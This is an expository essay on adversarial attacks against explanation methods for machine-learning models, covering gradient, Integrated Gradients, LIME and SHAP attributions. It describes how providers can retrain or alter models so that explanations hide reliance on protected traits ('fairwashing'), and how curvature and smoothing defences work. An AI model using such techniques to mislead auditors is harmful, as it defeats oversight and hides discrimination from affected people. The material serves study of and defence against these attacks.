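# The security of AI explanations, and the misuse of tools built to interpret AI models

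## Explanations, the people who rely on them, and the claim at issue

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the study of methods for finding out why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. Deep neural networks created most of the demand for these methods. A lender that uses a short list of written rules can point to the rule that led it to reject an application, but a neural network computes its output from a very large number of parameters, which are numbers set by automatic training. Even its developers cannot tell why it gave an output by reading these numbers. Researchers have therefore devised procedures, called explanation methods, that take a trained model and report what its output depended on. Such a report is called a post-hoc explanation.

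People act on AI explanations, which gives others a reason to falsify them. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) surveys more than 50 papers on how to falsify explanations and how to prevent it.

### Models and explanation methods

A model is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, a list of numbers called features, and returns a prediction $f(x)$, which may be a score or a class such as "dog". Baniecki and Biecek write an explanation method as a second function, $g$, which takes the model and the input and returns an explanation, $g(f, x)$. They call an explanation local if it explains a single prediction, and global if it summarises the model's behaviour over a whole dataset.

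*SoK: Explainable Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) describes predicting and explaining as fully disjoint components, so engineers can improve either one without changing the other. Because the two are separate, the explanation method $g$ may return an account that differs from what the model $f$ computes. An explanation is faithful if it agrees with the model's computation.

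Take a bank whose loan model has two features. The first, $x_1$, is the applicant's yearly income in units of 10,000 euros. The second, $x_2$, is 1 if the applicant lives in a certain district and 0 if not. Most residents of the district belong to one ethnic minority, so the district works as a stand-in for a protected trait. The model is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - 2x_2 - 3$$

and the bank lends when the score is zero or higher. An applicant from the district who earns 40,000 euros scores 4 − 2 − 3 = −1, and the bank turns her down. A colleague on the same pay who lives outside the district scores 1 and gets the loan. Nobody needs an explanation method for a model this small, but it is a convenient place to compare what the methods return.

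Most of the common explanations are attributions, which give each feature a number for its importance. For an image, the numbers are shown as a coloured overlay called a saliency map.

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the derivative of the output with respect to each feature. It measures how fast the score changes when that feature changes slightly. For the loan model it is (1, −2) for every applicant, so another 10,000 euros adds one point and living in the district subtracts two. The gradient captures the whole function here because the model is linear. Noppel (2026) points out in his doctoral dissertation, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, that gradients on deep networks are noisy and scattered.

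Sundararajan and colleagues introduced Integrated Gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The method compares the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$, a reference input that the analyst picks. It accumulates the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the result by how far each feature has moved:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

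The attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, so they divide the whole difference in output among the features. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes this property and two axioms behind the method. If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and get different predictions, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution. Two networks that compute the same function must also receive the same attributions. Suppose the bank's baseline is an applicant from outside the district who earns 50,000 euros and has a score of 2. The rejected applicant's attributions are then −1 for income and −2 for the district, which sum to −3, the gap between her score and the baseline score. The attribution for income is negative because she earns less than the baseline applicant, even though the gradient for income is positive. The method's developers conceded that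 it leaves out interactions between features and the logic the network uses.

Grad-CAM is a method for image networks. It uses a late layer that still preserves the layout of the picture. This layer holds a stack of activation maps, each of which records where some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each map by the average gradient of the chosen class's score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps and enlarges the sum to the size of the image. This produces a smooth, coarse saliency map that depends on the class. In Noppel's example of a photograph with a dog and a cat, the map for "labrador" covers the dog and the map for "tabby cat" covers the cat.

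*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which needs no gradients. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by greying out patches of an image, and records the model's output on each copy. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The coefficients of this linear model are the explanation. The loan model is itself linear, so the fit would recover its coefficients, 1 and −2.

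SHAP follows the same procedure with a different weighting, as Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) describe in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*. The weighting makes the coefficients equal to Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a payout fairly among players. In SHAP, the features are the players and the prediction is the payout. Each feature's share is the average change it makes to the prediction when it joins the features already present, taken over every order in which the features could join. The loan model's two features can join in only two orders, and both orders give −1 for income and −2 for the district against the same baseline.

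Unlike an attribution, a counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have produced a different decision. The model would have approved the rejected applicant's loan if her income had been 50,000 euros, and also if her address had been outside the district.

There are also methods that work on a network's internal activations, the intermediate values between input and output. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, review many of them, and three will matter later:

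- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a concept from the activations.
- A sparse autoencoder is a small, wide network that learns to rebuild the activations while only a few of its units are active at a time, in the hope that each unit corresponds to one concept.
- Feature visualization synthesizes an input that makes a chosen component of the network as active as possible.

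### Adversarial examples and prediction robustness

Baniecki and Biecek note that counterfactual explanations are closely related to adversarial examples. Both are altered inputs that produce a different prediction, but a counterfactual is used to interpret the model, whereas an adversarial example is altered slightly to fool it. In the usual formal version, the attacker looks for a point within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the input $x$ where the predicted class is wrong. Researchers have fooled image classifiers by changing a single pixel and have built solid objects that a classifier gets wrong in photographs from several viewpoints. With text, misspellings or swapped words can be enough.

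Prediction robustness means that such changes do not alter the model's output. The definition is easy to apply because the correct answer stays the same. A photograph of a dog with invisible noise added is still a photograph of a dog, so a new label is a mistake.

Adversarial training is a standard way to obtain this property. At each step of training, the developer attacks the current model to find the worst small change $\delta$ to each training input, and then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the error on those altered inputs, with the correct labels $y$ unchanged. If $L$ measures the error, the aim is

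$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The explanation method $g$ does not appear in this formula.

### Who uses explanations, and for what

Developers use explanations for debugging. In a case that Noppel recounts, Lapuschkin and colleagues examined an image classifier that seemed to recognise horses, and the explanations showed that it relied on a photographer's watermark on the horse pictures. Measuring accuracy on similar pictures would not have exposed this. Warnecke and colleagues similarly examined four security systems, two for Android malware, one for malicious PDF files and one for vulnerabilities in source code. In each, they found features that were unrelated to security but contributed strongly to the predictions.

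Explanations can also help an operator spot an attack in progress. An attacker who tampers with the training data can plant a backdoor that makes the model give an output the attacker chose whenever the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Because the trigger causes the output, an attribution tends to highlight it, and some defences search saliency maps for signs of a trigger.

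Auditors want to know whether a model relies on something it should not. In the loan case, a large attribution on the district would be the warning sign. The applicant may want to contest the decision, and to do that she needs to know what it was based on.

Some experimental evidence suggests that explanations affect how much people rely on a model. Noppel cites a study by Leichtmann and colleagues in which 410 participants picked mushrooms in a virtual forest and decided, with the help of an AI app, whether to eat them. Participants who also got Grad-CAM explanations had better calibrated trust in the app. He adds that the link between explanation and trust is still an open research question, and one study of one kind of explanation does not settle it.

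The provider, which in the loan case is the bank, runs the model and issues the explanation. The recipient is whoever relies on the explanation, such as a rejected applicant, an auditor, a court or an engineer. An outside attacker is a third party, such as a malware author who wants his program to get past a detector and the analyst to find nothing odd in the explanation. Noppel and Wressnegger classify attackers by whether they can alter only the input, the model, or the entire system, including the explanation method. Attackers may also want explanations for their own purposes. *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications* (2022) counts adversaries, alongside model users and designers, among the parties that use explanation methods in security.

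The provider of an explanation and its recipient rarely have the same access to the model. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM are white-box methods, so they require the model's parameters, which the provider has. LIME and SHAP are black-box methods. They require only submitting inputs and observing outputs, so an auditor can run them from outside, but they need many queries. LIME makes about 2,000 by default, while SmoothGrad, a white-box method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, runs the model about 50 times, which is a lot for a white-box method. As Noppel points out, the auditor's queries also go to the provider's whole system. That system may include preprocessing steps and several models, which the auditor usually cannot separate from outside.

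### The two claims

The first claim is that keeping explanations honest under attack is a different problem from keeping predictions correct under attack. It has five premises.

1. Explanations can change while predictions stay fixed. Two nearly identical inputs can get the same prediction from one model and very different explanations. So can a single input that goes through two models whose predictions agree.
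2. Explanation robustness needs a yardstick of its own. Roughly, it is the property that an attacker cannot make the explanation misreport the model. For a prediction it is enough to check that the class has not changed. An explanation may stay the same and be false, or change because the model's reasons really are different for the new input.
3. Protecting predictions does not protect explanations. An attacker can still distort the explanations of a model after its developer has made the predictions robust, for instance by adversarial training.
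4. The attacker is often the provider. Research on adversarial examples usually casts the model's owner as the victim. With explanations, the owner may be the party that gains from a false one, as a bank would if its loan model penalised a district.
5. Ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal the attack. Noppel and Wressnegger write this into their definition of a manipulated model: its accuracy on test data must be close to that of an honest model, or its predictions must match the honest model's on nearly every input.

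These premises need different kinds of evidence. One clear demonstration is enough to show that explanations can change while predictions stay fixed. Finding out how vulnerable explanations remain when predictions are robust requires measurement. If adversarial training also protected explanations, a defender worried only about altered inputs could use it to protect both, and the claim would apply only to cases where someone has tampered with the model or the explaining system. How often the provider is the attacker depends on incentives, which experiments on neural networks cannot measure.

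The second claim is that explanation methods and internal interpretability tools are dual-use, meaning that tools built to make models trustworthy and open to audit can also help someone attack a model or deceive its auditors.

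## How an explanation can change while the prediction stays the same

A model that comes with explanations has two outputs that an attacker can aim at, the prediction and the explanation. Noppel and Wressnegger classify attacks by whether the attacker alters, preserves or ignores each of them:

| Attack | Prediction | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only attack, such as an ordinary adversarial example | alter | ignore |
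| Explanation-preserving attack | alter | preserve |
| Prediction-preserving attack | preserve | alter |
| Joint attack | alter | alter |

Preserving both would not be an attack.

A prediction-preserving attack changes the explanation of a model's prediction without changing the prediction itself. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) describes a model that rightly rejects a loan request but comes with a wrong explanation, so the applicant cannot correct what was deficient in her request. The same kind of attack can also hurt the bank by attributing the rejection to the applicant's religion, which makes a sound model look discriminatory.

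An explanation-preserving attack changes the prediction but keeps the explanation looking normal. For example, an attacker might alter a photograph of a cancerous mole so that a classifier labels it harmless, while the saliency map still covers the dark patch that a doctor would look at. Vadillo and colleagues point out that an explanation that fitted the old prediction may clash with the new one, so they suggest that the attacker look for an ambiguous explanation that suits both classes, as the dark patch does.

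A joint attack changes both the prediction and the explanation. For example, in a photograph with a dog in front and a cat behind it, the attacker changes the label from "dog" to "cat" and moves the highlighted region from the dog to the cat, so that the explanation supports the mistake. Vadillo and colleagues expect expert users to notice most wrong outputs, and think that only this sort of ambiguity can fool them.

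Prediction-preserving attacks change the explanation of a model's prediction without changing the prediction itself. Researchers have traced them to two properties of trained models. The gradient can change direction sharply between very close inputs, and the training data leave much of a model's behaviour undetermined.

### Curvature

Consider the function

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 0.01\,\sin(100\,x_2)$$

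Its gradient is $(1, \cos(100\,x_2))$. At $x_2 = 0$ this is (1, 1), so a gradient explanation gives the two features equal importance. If $x_2$ rises to π/200 (about 0.016), the output increases by only 0.01, but the gradient becomes (1, 0) and the explanation gives $x_2$ no importance. At π/100 (about 0.031), the output returns to its original value, but the gradient is (1, −1), so $x_2$ appears to count against the outcome.

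The sine term adds a ripple only 0.01 high, so it barely changes the output. But the ripple is so narrow that its slope varies between 1 and −1, at a rate of up to 100 per unit of $x_2$. The prediction depends on the function's height, while the gradient explanation depends on its slope. Ordinary training penalises wrong heights and does not directly penalise low but steep ripples.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can exploit this in real image classifiers, and can even choose the explanation he gets. They took two photographs, for instance one of a dog and one of a cat, and used the cat's explanation as the target $t$. They then searched for a slightly altered dog photograph $\tilde{x}$ whose explanation matched the target while the network's output stayed close to its output on the original photograph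 $x$. To find it they minimised

$$\|g(f, \tilde{x}) - t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|f(\tilde{x}) - f(x)\|^2$$

by adjusting the pixels a little at a time. The number $\gamma$ sets how strongly the search penalises a change in the output.

There was a technical obstacle. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. Such a network is made of flat pieces joined at kinks, so within each piece the gradient is constant and the search has no direction in which to improve the explanation. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore ran the search on a copy of the network with softplus units, a rounded version of ReLU:

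$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1 + e^{\beta z})$$

For large $\beta$ the two are nearly the same. When the search was over, they tested the altered photograph on the original ReLU network.

"Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame" reports attacks on six explanation methods, including the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes importance scores backwards through the network one layer at a time. For each method, 100 randomly selected ImageNet photographs were altered so that their explanations would resemble a chosen target. The classifier, a standard image network called VGG-16, assigned every altered photograph to the same class as before, and the median change in its output was on the order of 0.001. The changes to the photographs were hardly visible, but the new explanations closely resembled their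 targets. In one demonstration, the target was a picture of the words "this explanation was manipulated". Results were comparable for three other network architectures and a second image dataset, CIFAR-10.

Since the output barely moves in these attacks, Dombrowski and colleagues analysed what happens when it does not move at all. The inputs that share one output value form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient always points at right angles to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it can turn the gradient a long way. Write $n(x)$ for the gradient scaled to length one. For a softplus network and two nearby inputs on the same contour, they proved that

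$$\|n(x) - n(\tilde{x})\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(x, \tilde{x}) \;\le\; \beta\, C\; d(x, \tilde{x})$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature of the contour in the neighbourhood, $d$ is the distance along the contour between the two inputs, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the network's weights. The proof also assumes that the gradient does not shrink towards zero nearby and that the contour is in one piece there.

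In the rippled function, raising $x_2$ from 0 to 0.016 and lowering $x_1$ by 0.01 keeps the output exactly the same. That path along the contour is about 0.019 long and the sharpest curvature is 100. A complete reversal of the scaled gradient would be a change of 2. By the first inequality, the scaled gradient can change by at most 1.9 along this path, and it actually changes by 0.77.

An upper bound of this kind guarantees that explanations are stable where curvature is low, but only for the gradient method. It does not prove that explanations are easy to manipulate where curvature is high. The stronger evidence that curvature causes the vulnerability is that reducing curvature made the attacks less effective.

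The $\beta$ in the bound suggests a remedy. Dombrowski and colleagues use the original network for predictions but compute explanations on a copy that has softplus units with a low $\beta$, around one, in place of its ReLU units. On already manipulated photographs, lowering $\beta$ restored the original explanation for all six methods. They also tested an attacker who knows about the smoothing and targets the smoothed explanation directly. This attacker did substantially worse than against unsmoothed explanations, but manipulation was still possible. SmoothGrad, which averages explanations over noisy copies of the image, protected about as well but needs many runs of the network instead of one.

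Smoothing makes the explanation less faithful, because the smoothed explanation is the gradient of the softplus copy, not of the network that made the prediction. For the rippled function, averaging the gradient over one full ripple gives (1, 0) everywhere. Most people would probably call that a better summary of the function than (1, 1), but it would mislead a recipient who wanted the exact slope at $x_2 = 0$.

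A later paper moves the repair into training. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, derived a simpler bound that also allows the output to change a little. It uses the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives, which records how fast each entry of the gradient changes with each feature. If the size of the Hessian never exceeds $H^*$, the gradient can change by at most $H^*$ times the length of the path between the two inputs. They proposed three ways of keeping the Hessian small:

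- weight decay, which penalises large weights during training
- smooth activation functions in the network itself, not just in the copy used for explaining
- a direct penalty on the Hessian at the training points.

Combining the defenses helped most. The researchers trained their networks on CIFAR-10, reaching up to 88% accuracy. To measure robustness, they added random Gaussian noise to the test images and compared the explanations before and after. Even small amounts of noise made an ordinary network's explanations much less similar, while lowering its accuracy only mildly. Random noise is an easier test than a perturbation chosen by an attacker, so the figures for the protected networks are best read as an upper estimate of their safety.

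The Hessian penalty also takes a lot of computation. An exact calculation requires one backward pass through the network per input pixel, so Dombrowski and colleagues estimated the size of the Hessian from random samples. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) used these remedies as baselines for its own method. It used the exact calculation only on three tabular datasets, describing it as usually infeasible elsewhere.

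### Freedom away from the data

An attacker who controls the model can change the explanation without changing the input. Suppose that in the loan case $x_1$ is now the applicant's income and $x_2$ is a wealth rating for her neighbourhood, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose also that the city is so segregated that the two numbers are equal for every real applicant. The bank's model is $f = x_2$, so it lends by neighbourhood wealth. Another model, $\tilde{f} = x_1$, lends by income. Both models give every real applicant the same score, so testing their predictions on real applicants cannot tell them apart. But the gradient of $f$ is (0, 1), while the gradient of $\tilde{f}$ is (1, 0).

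The bank is not limited to these two explanations. Since $x_1 - x_2$ is zero for every real applicant, it can add any multiple of it to the model for free:

$$f_c = x_2 + c\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

The gradient of $f_c$ is $(c, 1 - c)$, so the bank gets (1, 0) with $c = 1$, (0.5, 0.5) with $c = 0.5$, and (1000, −999) with $c = 1000$. The models give different scores only to applicants who do not exist, such as someone with the top income who lives in the poorest neighbourhood, the point (1, 0). The original model gives this applicant a score of 0, $\tilde{f}$ gives 1, and in general $f_c$ gives $c$.

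Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved that this freedom is general. Their main assumption is that real data lie on a smooth surface $S$ with far fewer dimensions, $d$, than the input has features, $D$. For photographs the idea is that almost all combinations of pixel values look like static, and the ones that look like something form a thin sheet among them. Let $f$ be any model with bounded derivatives and $t$ any target explanation, with attributions scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Then there is a model $\tilde{f}$ that agrees with $f$ everywhere on $S$ and whose explanation satisfies

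$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(g_i(\tilde{f}, x) - t_i(x)\big)^2 \;\le\; \frac{d}{D} \qquad \text{for every } x \text{ in } S$$

The two models agree along the $d$ directions that lie within the surface, so their gradients must also agree along them, which leaves the attacker with an error of at most 1 in each direction. The data don't constrain the gradient in the other $D - d$ directions, so the attacker can match it to the target there with zero error. The average error over all $D$ directions is therefore at most $d/D$.

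For the segregated city, $d/D$ is one half, which is a weak guarantee. Images give the attacker much more freedom to change the explanation. Anders and colleagues used 30 dimensions to approximate the surface for FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes with 784 pixels each, so $d/D$ is 30/784, or about 0.04.

The theorem assumes that real data lie on a thin surface. This is a widely accepted conjecture, but noisy data will lie near such a surface rather than exactly on it. The theorem guarantees that a suitable function exists, but not that anyone can train a network to compute it. The proof covers only the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and one variant of LRP. LIME and SHAP are vulnerable for a different reason. The altered copies they send to the model are often unrealistic inputs, and a rigged model can behave differently on them.

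The credit example in the same paper needs no deep network. A bank scores applicants by gender, coded 1 for men and −1 for women, and by income, with weights 0.9 and 0.1. Women do very badly under this model, and the gradient (0.9, 0.1) reveals the reliance on gender. The bank then adds the tax each applicant has paid as a feature. Tax is always 0.4 times income, so $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{tax}$ is zero for everybody. Adding 1,000 times that quantity to the score changes no applicant's result, but the weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax. Gender's share of the total attribution drops from 90% to less than 0.1%, and the score appears to depend on applicants' finances. Anders and colleagues illustrated this with synthetic applicants because the licences of the two real credit datasets they first used did not allow publication.

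They could not write down the altered model directly for image networks, so they trained it. They adjusted the original network's weights to keep the outputs on the training images close to the old ones while pushing every explanation towards a single target, a picture of the number 42. This worked on three image datasets, including on their test images. The new explanations scored around 0.8 against the target on the structural similarity index, where 1 means identical. The same altered network worked for three explanation methods, namely the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and Integrated Gradients.

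Anders and colleagues put the change in classification accuracy at about 0.2 percent. That is fair for two of the datasets, but on CIFAR-10 their own figures show accuracy falling from 92.47% to between 91.53% and 92.08%, depending on the explanation method, a loss of 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points. Training only approaches the theorem's perfect agreement, and getting close is harder with more complicated images. An auditor would still have trouble detecting a drop of that size without the original network for comparison.

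### Projecting onto the data

If the problem comes from directions in which real data never vary, one fix is to discard those directions. Anders and colleagues do this with tangent-space projection, which estimates the directions in which real data vary at a given input and keeps only the part of the gradient along them.

In the segregated city, real applicants vary only along the line where $x_1$ and $x_2$ rise together. Projecting a gradient onto that line replaces both entries with their average. Every gradient $(c, 1 - c)$, including (0, 1) and (1, 0), becomes (0.5, 0.5) because its entries add up to 1, so the bank's extra term no longer changes the explanation. In the credit example, the projected weights are about 0.90 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for tax in both the undisguised and the disguised model, which makes the discrimination visible again.

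In the city example, a bank that lends by address and a bank that lends by income now get the same explanation, (0.5, 0.5). Projection removes the manipulation, but it also removes the information an auditor would need to tell the two banks apart. This matters in discrimination cases, where the suspicion is often that a protected trait and an innocent feature are correlated. The method exposed the sexist bank because gender in that example was independent of income and tax.

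There are also practical limits, because the surface has to be estimated from data. For the two simpler datasets, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat plane through each image and its nearest neighbours in the training set. On CIFAR-10, the nearest neighbours of an image were not small variations of it, so they trained a separate network to learn the surface, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They describe the same task for ImageNet as expensive and challenging. An outside recipient would also need representative data, which the provider may not hand over.

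In tests, an attacker who knew about the defence and trained the network to distort the projected explanations directly had much less success, even when the training put more weight on the explanation. This is an experimental result on small images and not a guarantee, because an estimated surface can give the attacker back some freedom to change the explanation.

### Whether anything has been falsified

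One could object that nobody has lied. The gradient of $\tilde{f} = x_1$ is (1, 0). If the bank runs $\tilde{f}$, its model uses only income, and an explanation that gives all the importance to income is correct. On this view, the bank has changed its model, and the explanation has rightly changed with it.

I think the objection has some force for the two lenders in the segregated city, and anyone who compares them at the point (1, 0) must think so too.

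The two models are different policies, because they would treat a rich applicant from the poorest neighbourhood differently if one ever applied. The explanation (1, 0) accurately describes how $\tilde{f}$ would treat that applicant. The auditor is mistaken only if she concludes that real applicants now fare differently, because both models reject exactly the same people.

The objection is even stronger when only the accuracy stays the same. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, retrained image networks to produce misleading saliency maps, which reduced accuracy by around two percentage points. In their example of an income-prediction model, race and sex lose their importance in the explanation while the accuracy stays essentially the same. But two equally accurate models can make different mistakes, so we can't tell from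 accuracy alone whether the retrained model has stopped using race.

The disguised credit model is harder to defend. Its weight on gender is still 0.9, and women get the same scores as before. The huge weight on income correctly describes what would happen if an applicant's income rose while her tax stayed the same, but this cannot happen under the fixed tax rate. For any possible applicant, the income and tax terms cancel almost completely. Each number in the explanation is a correct derivative, but a recipient who ranks the features by these numbers will be wrong about what drives the decisions.

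An altered model can also make the same predictions as the original on every possible input. Classifiers usually compute a raw score for each class and then turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same quantity to all the scores therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that this lets anyone change the gradients of the raw scores arbitrarily.

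Suppose the bank's model has a raw score of $x_2$ for "approve" and 0 for "reject". The gradient of the approval score is (0, 1), so the explanation correctly gives all the importance to neighbourhood. Now add $x_1 - x_2$ to both scores, so that "approve" gets $x_1$ and "reject" gets $x_1 - x_2$. The difference is still $x_2$, so the probability of approval is the same as before for everyone, including the rich applicant from the poorest neighbourhood. But the gradient of the approval score is now (1, 0), so the explanation gives all the importance to income. The bank's lending policy has not changed, so the bank cannot defend the new explanation as a description of a new policy.

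*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the trick on an image network. The added quantity depended strongly on the units in one corner of the network's last pooling layer. Saliency maps computed from the raw (pre-softmax) scores became badly distorted, while maps computed from the probabilities did not change. Using the probabilities is therefore a simple fix for this particular trick, but Anders and colleagues note that explanation methods conventionally use the raw scores.

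When an attack changes the input and leaves the provider's model as it was, the objection is instead that the gradient at the altered photograph is correct for that photograph. This is true, just as the rippled function does have gradient (1, 0) at $x_2 = 0.016$. But a recipient who concludes from that gradient that $x_2$ has no influence will be wrong as soon as $x_2$ moves a little further. People read explanations as accounts of a decision, and a decision that holds across a neighbourhood of nearly identical photographs needs an account that holds there too. Researchers disagree on how to define explanation robustness, and therefore on how large that neighbourhood should be and what should stay constant within it.

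Explanations can also differ without an attack. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) compares classifiers that measure the distance between data points in different ways. Even when the classifiers perform similarly, their explanations may not be interchangeable, and the paper recommends that developers report which distance measure they chose. An auditor therefore cannot infer tampering just because two equally good models have different explanations.

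## What it means for an explanation to be robust

A tester can score a prediction against a label written in advance, because the label does not depend on the model. To score an explanation the same way, she would need a correct report of what the model did.

### What could play the part of the label

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, applied four explanation methods to a single output of a neural network that predicts diabetes. Integrated Gradients scored the patient's body mass index as evidence for the diagnosis, while SHAP scored it as evidence against. The methods disagreed without any attack because they define importance differently, and there is no ground truth to show which is right.

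*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two ways researchers use "ground truth". It can mean the features that determine the label in the world, or the features that influence the model's output. For the classifier that recognised horses by a photographer's watermark, the horse determines the label, but the watermark influences the output. An auditor needs to know what influences the output. But if an engineer retrains the classifier to ignore watermarks, the correct explanation of the same photograph changes, even though its label is still "horse".

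Miró-Nicolau and colleagues measure a model's behaviour by intervention. They remove one component $S_j$ of the input and record how far the output moves:

$$r_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

Testing an explanation by removing part of the input works well on synthetic data. The FunnyBirds dataset consists of computer-generated birds built from parts, so a program can draw the same bird without its wings. In a real photograph, somebody has to fill the hole where the wings were, and the model may react to the filling. Nine common explanation methods showed significant limitations in tests on synthetic images, tables and time series.

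Rawal and colleagues object to interventions of this kind in general. They want an explanation of real cases to be judged only by the model's behaviour on realistic inputs. Their measure, AXE, scores an explanation by how well its top-ranked features predict the model's output across a dataset.

Testing an explanation by intervention can give a different result from testing it with AXE. The bank in the segregated city lends by neighbourhood wealth, $f = x_2$. Changing only an applicant's income $x_1$ does not change the score, so by intervention the explanation (0, 1) is right and (1, 0) is wrong. AXE would score them equally, because for real applicants either income or neighbourhood wealth predicts the output perfectly. An auditor should prefer intervention if she wants to know how the bank would treat an unusual applicant, but AXE works just as well if she only wants to predict decisions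 about the bank's existing applicants.

### Stable, faithful, robust

Stability is much easier to measure than faithfulness because it only requires comparing explanations with each other. Warnecke and colleagues list accuracy, stability and robustness as separate criteria for explanations, and an extreme case shows why these criteria must be kept separate.

An explanation method that returns "all the importance belongs to income" for every input and every model is perfectly stable, because an attacker cannot change the explanation by altering either one. It is also useless, and its explanation is false for a bank that bases its lending decisions on neighbourhood. Rawal and colleagues would reject the method because they require explanations to depend on both the input and the model.

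A stability score alone does not measure whether an explanation is faithful to the model. The gradient of the linear loan model is (1, −2) for every applicant, and this constant explanation describes exactly how the model works. The gradient of the rippled function $x_1 + 0.01\sin(100x_2)$ swings back and forth as $x_2$ changes, but it is still the correct derivative at every point. The robustness that matters to an auditor involves both stability and faithfulness, because it depends on whether an attacker can create a gap between the explanation and the model.

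### The definitions in use

Formal definitions of explanation robustness mostly leave faithfulness out and limit how far explanations may move. Noppel and Wressnegger found that they share one template. For any two inputs $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ that satisfy some restriction, the two explanations must satisfy some constraint. The literature uses three constraints:

- Equivalence requires the two explanations to be the same.
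- Similarity requires them to differ by no more than a fixed bound $\epsilon$.
- The Lipschitz condition makes the allowance proportional to the distance between the inputs, with a fixed factor $K$:

$$\text{distance}\big(g(f,x),\, g(f,\tilde{x})\big) \;\le\; K \cdot \text{distance}(x, \tilde{x})$$

With $K = 2$ and inputs 0.03 apart, the explanations may differ by at most 0.06. The rippled function far exceeds this limit. Its gradient changes by 1.99, from (1, 1) at $x_2 = 0$ to about (1, −0.99) at $x_2 = 0.03$. Noppel and Wressnegger allow the tester to rescale one explanation by a positive number before comparing them, so that only relative importance counts, but even the best rescaling leaves a difference of about 1.41.

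The restrictions determine which pairs of inputs the tester has to compare. A definition may cover only pairs within a distance $\delta$ of each other, only pairs that the model puts in the same class, or only pairs that meet both conditions. Some definitions require the same class because explanations of "dog" and "cat" explain different outputs, so a large difference between them need not be a fault. A definition may also apply around one chosen input or to all inputs.

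Some of these definitions imply others. Adding a restriction always weakens a definition, because fewer pairs of inputs have to satisfy it. Equivalence implies similarity. The Lipschitz condition for nearby inputs implies similarity for nearby inputs if $\epsilon$ is at least $K\delta$, so with $K = 2$ and $\delta = 0.03$ it guarantees similarity within 0.06. Similarity does not imply the Lipschitz condition, because similarity within 0.06 allows the explanations of two inputs 0.001 apart to differ by 0.05, while the Lipschitz condition with $K = 2$ allows a difference of at most 0.002.

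If the Lipschitz condition holds for nearby inputs everywhere, it also holds for distant ones, provided that the straight line between any two inputs consists of valid inputs. One can divide the line into short steps and add up the changes in explanation allowed at each step. If equivalence instead requires all nearby inputs to have the same explanation, and short steps connect every input to every other, then all inputs must have the same explanation, as in the constant method. Both arguments may fail under the class restriction, since the path from one dog photograph to another may pass through inputs that the model classifies as cats.

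Noppel and Wressnegger reject three definitions of robustness as too strict to be useful: equivalence for all inputs, similarity for all inputs, and equivalence for all inputs of one class. The third would leave each class with a single explanation.

Researchers use these names inconsistently. Noppel and Wressnegger report that Wang and colleagues use "attributional robustness" for the Lipschitz condition around an input, with or without the restriction to nearby inputs. The groups led by Ivankay and by Sarkar use the same name for the weaker requirement that nearby inputs of the same class have similar explanations. Levine and colleagues consider similarity of explanations among nearby inputs of any class, but do not name it. The curvature bound of Dombrowski and colleagues also belongs with the weaker kind. Papers that share a definition may still use different values of $K$, $\epsilon$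 or $\delta$, or measure the difference between explanations differently, for instance by how many top-ranked features they share. A claim that a method is robust therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition its developers used.

In research on advice to rejected applicants, "robust" has yet another meaning. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) describes a recommendation as robust if it still works when the person carries it out imperfectly. The applicant from the district received a correct counterfactual explanation, that she needs an income of 50,000 euros, but it included no margin. If she reaches 49,900, she still scores −0.01 and the bank rejects her again.

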